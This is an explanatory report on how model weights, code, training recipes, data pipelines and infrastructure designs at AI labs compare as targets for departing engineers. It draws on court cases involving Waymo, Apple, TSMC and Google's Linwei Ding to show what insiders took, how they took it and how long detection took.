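# Model weights, code, designs and training recipes as targets of theft by departing engineers at AI labs

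## What a frontier AI lab holds and where each asset is kept

Technology companies have long lost secrets to departing engineers, employees who have legitimate access and take material shortly before or after leaving. At chip, car and software companies, that material has mostly been documents and source code. Courts often have to decide whether it was a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

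Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold many documents and a lot of source code. They also hold model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which fill a very large file or set of files. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model. How well the older cases predict what an engineer would take from an AI lab therefore depends on the asset. There are at least five: weights, source code, training recipes, data pipelines and infrastructure designs. A sixth, know-how, is kept in people's heads and not on disk.

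### How a lab makes a model

A large language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with numbers stored in the model to predict the next fragment of text. These stored numbers are the weights, or parameters. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) defines them as the specific values that a neural network uses to generate its outputs. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the model repeatedly predicts a fragment of real text, and the software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

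A lab collects training text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind to keep. The code and rules that do this are called the data pipeline. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, gives the example of C4, a public collection of web text, where filtering decisions materially affected how well the resulting models performed.

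The pipeline code that filters training data is far smaller than the data itself and would fit easily on a memory stick. The Pile, a public dataset, takes up 800 GB. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, told Rodriguez and Harris of a rumour that the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 came to more than ten terabytes.

The training recipe is the set of choices that produce a model, including its architecture (the layout of the calculation), the data mixture, the settings and the order of the training stages. It also includes what the lab tried that failed. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final run of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. They also cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Hardware serves many projects, so the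 gap between the two figures doesn't measure what the V3 recipe cost, but it suggests that the final run is a small part of the work behind a recipe.

Infrastructure designs are the documents and code that describe the chips, networks and cluster software a lab uses to train models and serve them to customers. They include methods for splitting a model's working memory across many chips and for packing many users' requests onto the same hardware. Getting thousands of chips to work as one machine takes specialised skill. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Paris company Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 from scratch for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. That is nearly six million chip-hours if every chip ran the whole time.

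Source code is the human-readable text of the programs that do this work. It is the broadest of the five assets and overlaps with the others, since a data pipeline is largely code and a recipe partly is. When comparing assets, it helps to treat source code as the lab's general software, meaning its training programs, tools for running experiments, tests, and the software that answers customers' requests.

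The long first training run produces a model that predicts text well but follows instructions badly. Labs deal with this in shorter stages called post-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, software scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mistral credits three further weeks of this training with much of Large 4's improvement at coding, including a rise from 28% (by the company's own measurement) to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Labs save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. A lab therefore has many sets of weights for each model it releases, and most of them are unfinished or out of date.

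Some of a lab's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An engineer may know that a particular wobble in the error curve usually means bad data rather than a bad setting, or that the team dropped an idea because of a bug and never went back to it. One theme that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified in their experts' remarks, insights as ideas, covered things a person could share in a thirty-minute call and the importance of knowing what does not work.

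### The size of a weight file

Of the five assets, weights are the only one whose size follows from a formula. Each parameter is one number, and each number takes up a fixed amount of storage:

size of the weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Mistral (2026) lists Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters. The file takes up 1.05 TB at one byte per parameter, or 2.1 TB at two bytes, which records each number more precisely. The model uses only about 52 billion parameters at any one step, because it sends each fragment of text through a small selection of its parts. This reduces the computation needed to run the model but not the size of the file, since different text needs different parts.

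Mistral is a convenient example because it publishes its weights and parameter counts, while labs that keep their weights private often keep the counts private too. A closed model with about as many parameters as Mistral's Large 4 would take up a similar amount of storage.

The same model can be stored with different numbers of bytes per parameter. Mistral says its earlier Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, runs in a one-byte format on newer Nvidia chips and a four-bit (half-byte) format on older ones. Its weights would therefore take up about 675 GB in the first format and 340 GB in the second. Large 4 at half a byte per parameter would take up a little over 0.5 TB. Rounding the parameters this much usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

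The formula roughly matches the minimum chip memory that Mistral's *Model weights* lists for the company's older models. A model with 12 billion parameters needs 28 GB in a two-byte format and 16 GB in a one-byte format, where the formula gives 24 and 12. The extra 4 GB in both cases is presumably for the calculation itself. For a model with 123 billion parameters, *Model weights* lists 250 GB, and the formula gives 246 GB at two bytes per parameter.

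Checkpoints saved partway through a training run can be several times bigger than the final weights. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and a lab has to save those too if it wants to resume an interrupted run. At three numbers per parameter and four bytes per number, a checkpoint for a model the size of Large 4 would take up about 12.6 TB. A thief who only wanted to run the model would not need the running averages.

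Everything else is tiny by comparison. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a complete custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code. At 50,000 lines and 40 characters a line, that is 2 MB. The sizes below for code and documents are order-of-magnitude illustrations, not figures from any particular lab.

| Item | Working | Size | How many would fit in the space of the one-byte weights |
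|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 weights, one byte per parameter | 1.05 trillion × 1 byte | 1.05 TB | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 weights, two bytes per parameter | 1.05 trillion × 2 bytes | 2.1 TB | half of one |
| Large code repository with its history (illustrative) | assumed | 1 GB | about 1,000 |
| Design document with diagrams (illustrative) | assumed | 5 MB | about 200,000 |
| Code for a custom training pipeline (illustrative) | 50,000 lines × 40 bytes | 2 MB | about 500,000 |
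| Configuration file with the settings for a run (illustrative) | 250 lines × 40 bytes | 10 kB | about 100 million |

File sizes are similarly uneven in a public release. Mistral's folder for its Medium 3.5 model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, holds 267 GB, and one of the text files beside the weights is about 2 kB.

Weights are slow and conspicuous to move because their files are much larger than those of the other assets. Size is a poor guide to how easily the other assets can be taken, though. Two megabytes of code fits on any laptop but is far too much to memorize, while the central idea of a training recipe may be short enough to remember without trying.

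### Six properties

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term algorithmic insight for the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term excludes weights, raw datasets and general public knowledge, unless a lab has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Training recipes are full of such insights. Data pipelines, source code and infrastructure designs also contain them, mixed in with much routine material.

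They describe an insight by six properties, four of which affect how easily it leaks. Size includes complexity as well as bytes, since a few lines of pseudocode are easier to steal than a complicated engineering system. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight is kept, such as a design document, source code, a slideshow for the leadership or someone's memory. Observability is how much an outsider could work out without any theft, for instance by studying a model's answers and how long they take.

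The other two properties affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays better than what is publicly available. That depends on how fast the field moves past it and how soon somebody else discovers it independently.

This scheme is based on a literature scan and the judgement of 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025. Most of them worked in some kind of security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The panel was well suited to judging how secrets escape from organisations, but less so to judging how recipes circulate inside a lab, which the study did not measure. The properties in the scheme are fairly commonsensical, though, and don't depend much on who was consulted.

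The entries below are judgements about a typical large lab. They extend the study's scheme, which does not rate particular assets against the six properties or apply those properties to weights.

| Property | Model weights | Source code | Training recipe | Data pipeline | Infrastructure designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 to 2 TB for a trillion parameters | Megabytes to a few gigabytes | Kilobytes; the key idea may be one sentence | Megabytes, without the data | Megabytes for documents; chip layouts can be much larger |
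| Access | Many people use the model, few need to copy the file | Most engineers, each for some part | Training researchers and whoever they brief | Data and training teams | Hardware, network and cluster teams, some suppliers |
| Medium | Files on central servers | Shared repositories, with copies on laptops | Settings files, documents, chat messages, memory | Code, written rules, memory | Documents, diagrams, code, the machines themselves |
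| Observability | Values hidden, outputs open to every user | Hidden | Partly visible in outputs, speed and test scores | Mostly hidden | Partly visible in speed and price |
| Transferability | Runs on any adequate hardware, but stays one model | Often tied to the lab's other systems | High, across models and generations | High where the data are similar | High for general methods, low for custom chips |
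| Shelf life | Until a comparable model is public | Long for general tools, short for experiments | Weeks to years | Weeks to years | Perhaps one generation of hardware |

The shelf-life row is the least certain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others might for years. An outsider can rarely tell in advance how long a given recipe's advantage will last.

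Weights are hard to classify by observability. Nobody outside the lab can read them, but anyone with an account can query the model and train a second model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it lets an outsider get some of the model's capabilities without an insider's help. An outsider has no comparable way to get part of the value of a data pipeline, for example.

The first row matters most for a departing engineer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture on which today's language models depend. The idea is compact enough that, according to participants in the workshop, something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The mechanism was published in 2017, so the example shows how small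 an important idea can be, but not how often such ideas leak. Most of a lab's secrets are small, so a lab that secured only its weights would leave most of its secrets unprotected.

### One recipe in several places

The columns of the table overlap in practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe can exist at once as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in the heads of the people who developed it. Each form can be stolen in a different way, by copying the code, taking the document or getting a developer to talk. They therefore decline to match each type of insight with its own set of controls, warning that such a mapping would be incomplete and potentially misleading.

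A hypothetical example shows how a training recipe can spread inside a company. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the efficiency of a new recipe depends on the training data. She asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe, including its settings and supporting analysis, into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read. She then downloads it to her laptop. Nobody means any harm, but the recipe is now in the training team's repository, on a commercial messaging service, on a laptop and to some degree in the memory of everyone who read the message, and the company has no way to count the copies. The example starts from a firm with no internal barriers, which may be unfair to real labs. In a version with ordinary good security but still no barriers between teams, the company at least logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the full recipe.

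Weights overlap with the lab's other assets because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. But Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that one cannot always fully infer even a model's exact architecture from its weights. What the lab tried and abandoned is harder still to recover, because those experiments were recorded in other files or not at all.

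The overlap makes the older cases harder to interpret. A court filing may describe a theft as a number of documents or code files, which doesn't establish which assets were taken. A single design document might hold an infrastructure design, part of a training recipe and some rules for filtering data.

With that caution, the older cases should be a fair guide to four of the five assets. Source code, written recipes, data pipelines and infrastructure designs are all small, many employees need them for ordinary work, and copies end up on laptops. The drawings and code that engineers have taken from other industries are similar in these ways. Weights have no close counterpart in those cases, at least in their combination of size and access. Engineers seldom need a personal copy of a terabyte file for their daily work.

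Engineers also carry know-how in their memory. Those in older industries had just as much of it and surely took it to new employers. But companies usually discover a theft by finding a trail of copied files, and memory leaves none, so the cases found this way will include many downloads and very little of what people remembered, however much of it they took.

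## What engineers took from chip, car and software companies

Court papers from four theft cases at older technology companies describe what an engineer took, how, and who noticed. One case concerns Google's self-driving car project, two concern Apple's, and one concerns the chip maker Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC). Some of the details come from guilty pleas and verdicts, and others from a judge's preliminary findings or from accusations that prosecutors still had to prove.

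### Anthony Levandowski and Waymo

Anthony Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and helped to found its self-driving car project, which became the company Waymo in December 2016. When he left, he ran the team building its LiDAR, a sensor that maps the car's surroundings by sending out laser pulses and measuring their reflections. The project's engineers kept circuit-board drawings and schematics in a password-protected repository, and presentations and spreadsheets on Google Drive, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019).

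The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017) gives the fullest account of the theft. In it, Judge William Alsup decided how far to restrain Uber, Levandowski's next employer, before trial. On 3 December 2015 Levandowski searched the company intranet for how to log in to the repository. On 11 December he installed the software it required and downloaded over 14,000 files, totaling 9.7 GB, including 2 GB from LiDAR folders. Three days later he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. He exported six more documents from Google Drive in January and resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. That August Uber bought his new company, Otto, for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving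 work.

The average file in the download was about 0.7 MB. Of the 33 counts in the US Department of Justice's indictment, 26 concern files from the repository, nearly all of them designs for circuits, lasers and motors. The other seven concern documents from Google Drive. Four of those are instructions, the closest thing in the case to a recipe, such as how to calibrate the long-range LiDAR once it is on the car and how to test and assemble the short-range one. Prosecutors counted at least 20 files from Google Drive, more than Alsup did, because their count went back to October 2015.

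Waymo encrypted traffic to the repository and regularly audited the list of authorized users, which included Levandowski. The company became suspicious in the summer of 2016, when several employees left to join him, and a Google forensic engineer found the download around October, about ten months after it happened. The same search turned up eight documents that two of those employees had exported before leaving. One of them swore that he had exported his five for work and kept no copies, which a download log can't confirm or disprove.

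It was much harder to establish what Uber gained from the files. Searches of its servers found none of them, but Alsup pointed out that Levandowski could consult them on his own devices and that such use might be virtually untraceable. He also found that two design choices in Uber's current sensor matched Waymo's closely enough to raise serious questions. Waymo said it had taken months of trial and error to arrive at one of these specifications, and then years to validate it. An Uber engineer testified that the choice mattered little and that the value was easy to type. Alsup didn't believe him, but the testimony does suggest that a specification can take months to develop and still be short.

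Alsup also found that some of the 121 trade secrets Waymo had listed were general engineering principles, one of them "nothing more than Optics 101". Waymo had traced few of the 121 into Uber's technology. An earlier Uber sensor, which Otto had been developing when Uber bought the company, never became a working prototype. If Levandowski did consult the files for that project, they weren't enough to make it succeed. He had drawings of many parts and had led the team that designed them, but Waymo's sensors had thousands of hardware and software components and years of testing behind them.

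Waymo and Uber settled after four days of trial, according to Quartz, so no jury decided whether Uber had used the files. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of the 33 counts, which concerned an internal document of weekly status updates, and prosecutors dropped the rest. He accepted an estimate that his theft had caused a loss of up to $1.5 million. In August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, from the US Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Alsup called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned Levandowski the following January.

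### Two engineers on Apple's car project

Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards for Apple's self-driving car. On 30 April 2018, just back from paternity leave, he told his supervisor that he was resigning to move to China and be near his sick mother. Later in the meeting he said he would be working for XMotors, also known as Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car start-up. The supervisor found him evasive and brought in a member of Apple's security staff. Apple took back his phones and laptop and cut off his access.

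*Criminal Complaint*, by Eric Proudfoot (2018), the FBI agent on the case, describes what Apple found when it checked its records the next day. Zhang had generated 3,390 rows of activity in a database of technical documents on 28 and 29 April, compared with 1,484 in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. In another database he had generated 581 rows on 28 April alone, nearly as many as in the whole previous month. Badge records and cameras placed him on campus that Saturday night, while he was still on leave. He left within an hour carrying a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

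Zhang first denied having been there, then admitted that he had taken the data and sent it to his wife's laptop by AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless file transfer. He also admitted to removing two circuit boards and a Linux server from a lab. When he handed over the laptop, Apple found a folder of about 40 GB on it and eventually judged about 60% of the machine's data "highly problematic". Fortune (2022) puts the theft at 24 GB, which is presumably 60% of 40 GB. Zhang told the FBI that he had moved the files because he had to return his work laptop and wanted access to them later.

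The criminal charge rested on one 25-page PDF with the schematics of a single circuit board. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced to four months (NTD, *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*). Proudfoot offered no evidence that any file reached XMotors, and Apple had the laptop two days after Zhang resigned. Even with all 40 GB, XMotors would have had schematics, reference manuals and prototype requirements for parts of a car that Apple was still developing.

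In January 2019, a colleague reported seeing Jizhong Chen, another hardware engineer on the project, photographing it with a wide-angle lens. Apple then found more than 2,000 files with confidential information on his personal computer, according to the complaint against him (CNN, 2019). He acknowledged backing up his work computer to his own hard drive. Investigators also found photographs of his work computer's screen, which bypassed Apple's network monitoring.

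Chen said that the backup was an "insurance policy" for his job prospects in case Apple dismissed him at the end of a performance-improvement plan, according to AFP's *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). The FBI arrested him a day before he was due to fly to China, where he had applied for a job with a self-driving car company. Some of the photographs dated back to June, the month Apple had hired him. If the dates are right, he began taking pictures about seven months before a colleague reported him and long before he had any reason to expect dismissal. These details come from charging papers, which don't establish that anyone else received the files.

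### Chip recipes photographed from a screen

A chip factory builds up circuits on a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps. It lays down a thin film, prints a pattern on it, etches away the exposed material, cleans the wafer and repeats the cycle. Engineers choose the gases, pressure, temperature, power and time for each step, and they call a working combination a recipe. Finding one takes many trial wafers.

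Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC in a unit concerned with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. He then joined the marketing division of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells manufacturing equipment to TSMC. According to prosecutors cited in Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026), he repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, including secrets about the etching equipment for TSMC's advanced 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said the purpose was to let Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its machines. Reuters' *Taiwan prosecutors indict three people for stealing TSMC trade secrets* (2025), which covered the original charges, described the aim as helping the company compete for TSMC's orders.

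Chen Li-ming had his former colleagues open internal files on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a repost on a Chinese news portal, says they met in restaurants and private homes and that he obtained more than ten documents. That count is second-hand, so it indicates only the scale. Another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, lacked permission to use the database he wanted. From May 2024 to June 2025 he logged in with a colleague's password without the colleague's knowledge, photographed what he found and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming.

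TSMC reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025, after an internal investigation found irregularities. By then the photographing had gone on for nearly two years. During their investigation, prosecutors found more TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage. Focus Taiwan links this discovery to further indictments over 14-nanometre technology. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and two other TSMC engineers to three and two years. The appeals failed in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

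The judge said that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years in TSMC* (2026). The court also penalised the subsidiary, Tokyo Electron Taiwan, for failing to supervise him, though Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any organisational involvement. A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence for deleting image files that Chen had copied. TSMC said during the investigation that Tokyo Electron Taiwan was not a competitor and that the secrets had gone no further, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026).

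Tokyo Electron makes machines and had no factory that could turn these photographs into 2-nanometre chips, but that hardly mattered for its purposes. It already knew how to build etching equipment, but not how a particular customer ran it. Even a dozen or so documents can be worth a lot to a company in that position.

In a South Korean case, an engineer was reportedly accused of copying out the steps of Samsung's memory-chip process by hand for the Chinese memory maker CXMT. If the accusation is right, no file or photograph had to leave Samsung. CXMT has its own factories, so it would be better placed than Tokyo Electron to make chips from a manufacturing recipe.

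A chip recipe is the closest older parallel to a training recipe. Both are short lists of steps and settings that took a lot of expensive trial and error to find. Knowing what failed is useful in both fields. The TSMC material included experimental results, which could save a rival some trial wafers, much as a lab's notes on failed experiments could save a rival some training runs. The important pages of either recipe fit in a few photographs.

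The parallel between chip recipes and training recipes is weaker when the recipient tries to use them. An etching recipe works with particular machines, gases and wafers, and engineers often have to retune it even for a second machine of the same model. The recipient also needs a matching factory, which takes years and billions of dollars to build. To use a training recipe, a company needs data and compute, which it can buy or rent in fairly standard units. Data may be the bigger obstacle, since a recipe that relies heavily on a lab's private data is incomplete without it.

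A stolen training recipe should be easier to use at another company than a stolen chip recipe. The recipient can try parts of it on a small model in days, whereas a wafer takes weeks or months to pass through a factory. The chip cases therefore probably understate what an AI lab would lose from the same number of photographed pages, at least if the recipient has enough compute.

### How long before leaving

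The best-known research on the timing of these thefts comes from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that collects cases of insider crime. In 2011 it published a model of intellectual property theft based on 48 cases. The thieves were mostly technical or sales staff who already had access to the material, and they often took things they had worked on. Most took at least some of the material within about a month of resigning.

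Of the four cases above, only Zhang's fits that pattern neatly, because he did most of his known downloading two days before he resigned. Levandowski exported his January documents 23 and 16 days before leaving, but his main download came 47 days before, and the earliest file in the indictment dates from 69 days before. If Waymo had checked only his last 30 days, it would have found six documents and missed 14,000, along with the wiping of his laptop.

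The other two cases don't fit at all. Jizhong Chen had not resigned when his colleague reported him, and he had apparently been taking photographs since his first month. At TSMC, Chen Li-ming had already left when he sought the secrets, and the engineers who showed them to him still worked there. A check on departing employees would not have examined any of them at the right time, unless it had picked up Chen Li-ming's earlier activity, which is not what the court convicted him for.

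### What the cases have in common

| | Levandowski, Google | Zhang, Apple | Jizhong Chen, Apple | Chen Li-ming and others, TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | Circuit designs, calibration and test instructions, status updates | Schematics, manuals, reports, some hardware | Backup of work computer, photographs | 2-nanometre etching data and experimental results |
| Amount | Over 14,000 files (9.7 GB), plus at least 20 documents | About 40 GB in one folder | Over 2,000 files | Reportedly more than ten documents |
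| Route | Company laptop, then portable storage | AirDrop to his wife's laptop | Personal hard drive and camera | Phone photographs of screens |
| What raised suspicion | Colleagues leaving to join him | His manner when resigning | A colleague who saw him taking photographs | Irregularities in an internal investigation |
| Delay before discovery | About ten months | Days | About seven months | Nearly two years |
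| Where the material turned up | Not on Uber's servers | His wife's laptop | His own devices | TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage |
| Legal footing | Guilty plea on one count | Guilty plea on one count | Charges | Final convictions |

Apart from Chen Wei-chieh, who borrowed a password, the insiders in the table could open what they took as part of their normal jobs. Apple's limits on access were fairly strict for a large company. About 5,000 of its more than 135,000 full-time employees officially knew about the car project, but about 2,700 of those could still use one or more of the databases from which Zhang downloaded.

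The engineers mostly took documents that engineers write for each other, such as drawings, instructions and test results. AI labs keep their recipes, data rules and infrastructure designs in the same sorts of documents. All the hauls were far smaller than a frontier model. The largest, Zhang's 40 GB, is about one twenty-sixth of the size of Mistral Large 4's weights at one byte per parameter. But 40 GB is enough for a model of 12 billion parameters at two bytes each, so an engineer could steal a small model using only the routes in the table.

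The quantity taken is a poor measure of how serious a theft was, and the legal consequences also depended on the country. Chen Li-ming was sentenced to ten years for photographing a small number of documents, under a Taiwanese national security law that covers key technologies. Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months after taking more than 14,000 files. In each of the two American convictions, the charge that led to conviction concerned a single document.

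In the three American cases, the court papers attribute the first suspicion to a supervisor, a colleague and a run of resignations, not to software. Logs became decisive only once somebody had a reason to read them. Apple's database recorded Zhang's burst of activity as it happened, but the staff who ran the database reviewed it after he had resigned, which was still soon enough to recover the laptop. Similar evidence sat in Waymo's records for ten months.

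### The thefts that nobody sees

These cases are public because someone noticed the theft, the company reported it or sued, and there was enough proof to go to court. Many other thefts must have gone unnoticed, unreported or unproven, and those are likely to differ from the public cases.

Bulk copying from a company system is relatively easy to prove, because the system usually keeps a record. When an employee photographs a screen or takes notes by hand, the record shows only that the employee opened a file, which is routine. Photographs and handwritten notes are therefore probably underrepresented in the public cases, as is remembered know-how. This bias matters more for AI labs than for Waymo, because the valuable part of a training recipe may be only a page long.

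Another problem with the evidence on timing is that companies look hardest at people who are leaving. Apple went through Zhang's records because he had resigned, and Waymo went through Levandowski's because his colleagues were following him out. If investigators mostly search the weeks before a departure, most of what they find will date from those weeks, and they will rarely catch an engineer who copied a design in her second year and left in her fifth. CERT's figure has the same problem because it is based on cases that had already come to light.

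Companies also have reasons to keep a theft quiet. A lawsuit reveals that their security failed, and it can put the secret itself at risk. The public version of Alsup's order omits the LiDAR specifications, and Waymo had to argue for months about which of its 121 claimed trade secrets qualified. A company that can get its files back and a signed promise from the former employee may well stop there. Prosecutors narrow the public record further by charging what they can prove most easily. Zhang's 25-page schematic and Levandowski's status updates were convenient evidence, but not necessarily the most valuable things taken.

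These cases still show what is possible. An engineer on the approved list pulled 14,000 files out of an encrypted and audited repository, and Google took ten months to notice. But the cases don't show how often such theft happens. About 5,000 Apple employees knew about its car project, and prosecutors charged two of the project's engineers within about seven months. Nobody knows how many of the others copied something that Apple never looked for.

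## What staff have taken, or are accused of taking, from AI companies

Four public cases involve material from companies that build frontier AI models. In one, a jury convicted a Google engineer who had copied designs for the computers Google uses to train its models. The other three involve xAI and OpenAI and are based on allegations.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google trains and runs its Gemini models in data centres where thousands of chips work together as one machine. Some are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs, and others are graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helps the GPUs run efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software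 that manages it and the AI models that run on it.

Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs: the chip's instruction sets and internal specifications, the design and performance of the chips and the machines built around them, and the software that lets the chips communicate and divides work among them. Two concern the machines Google built to hold its GPUs and the software for those machines. The last two concern a chip and the software used in the SmartNIC, a network card that handles traffic so that a server's main processor doesn't have to.

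All seven categories are infrastructure designs, and none of them covers weights, a training recipe or a data pipeline.

From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google had a system that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Prosecutors said Ding's method helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because the system couldn't match the new PDFs with Google's own documents.

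Accounts differ on how much he took. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500 files, which appears to come from the first indictment, of March 2024. The 2025 indictment that replaced it lists more than 1,000 unique files. At trial, prosecutors cited more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. The jury had to read only part of the material, a little over 100 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

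At a generous 100 kB a page, 2,000 pages take up 200 MB, about one five-thousandth of the size of Mistral Large 4's weights at one byte per parameter.

### Whom the files were for

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company that planned to write software for training AI on GPUs. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, where he joined meetings to raise money for the company.

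By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded and was running his own company, Zhisuan. It proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that decides which jobs run on which chips. According to the indictment, Google's version was the "brain" of the data centres where he worked. In November he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

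Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and no public evidence shows that Zhisuan built anything from them. A start-up would have struggled to use the designs for Google's TPUs anyway, because Google doesn't sell those chips and a new company couldn't easily make its own. The GPU documents look more useful, since other companies can buy GPUs.

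### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google noticed, and on 8 December an investigator spoke to him. Ding said he wanted evidence of the work he had done and had no intention of leaving. He also signed a statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's information. The investigator didn't know about the 1,000 files from the previous year, and Ding didn't mention them.

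According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement. By then he had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

Google discovered the main theft on about 29 December, when it learned that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

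On paper, Google restricted these documents to employees whose work concerned them, logged transfers to services such as Dropbox, and automatically limited network access for staff travelling in China. It also had an alert for anyone who appeared to be in two places at once, such as someone whose badge was scanned in California while they were logged in from abroad. Ding had a colleague scan his badge on three days in December 2023 when he was in China. If he was also online on those days, the scans should have triggered the alert, but prosecutors didn't mention an alert.

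Ding's timing fits CERT's one-month pattern even less well than Levandowski's did. A check of the 30 days before he resigned would have found the December uploads but nothing from 2022 or the spring of 2023. The thefts for which the jury convicted him ended in April 2023, more than eight months before he resigned. But Google had kept its logs, and once it had a reason to search them without a time limit, it found the uploads quickly.

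### The verdict, the appeals and the sanctions

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria decided that prosecutors hadn't proved this, and on 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

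The economic espionage charges failed partly because of timing. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding cited Chinese policy to investors, applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and planned to sell services to state-controlled bodies, but it dated from the last months of 2023, after the copying they based the charges on. Chhabria also found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

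Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In the August ruling he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). At sentencing on 1 September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Perhaps he thought the copying was systematic but the plan for using what was copied was feeble, which would fit the evidence fairly well.

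Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria said didn't reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. A range that low suggests the calculation assigned little or no financial loss to the files.

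Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

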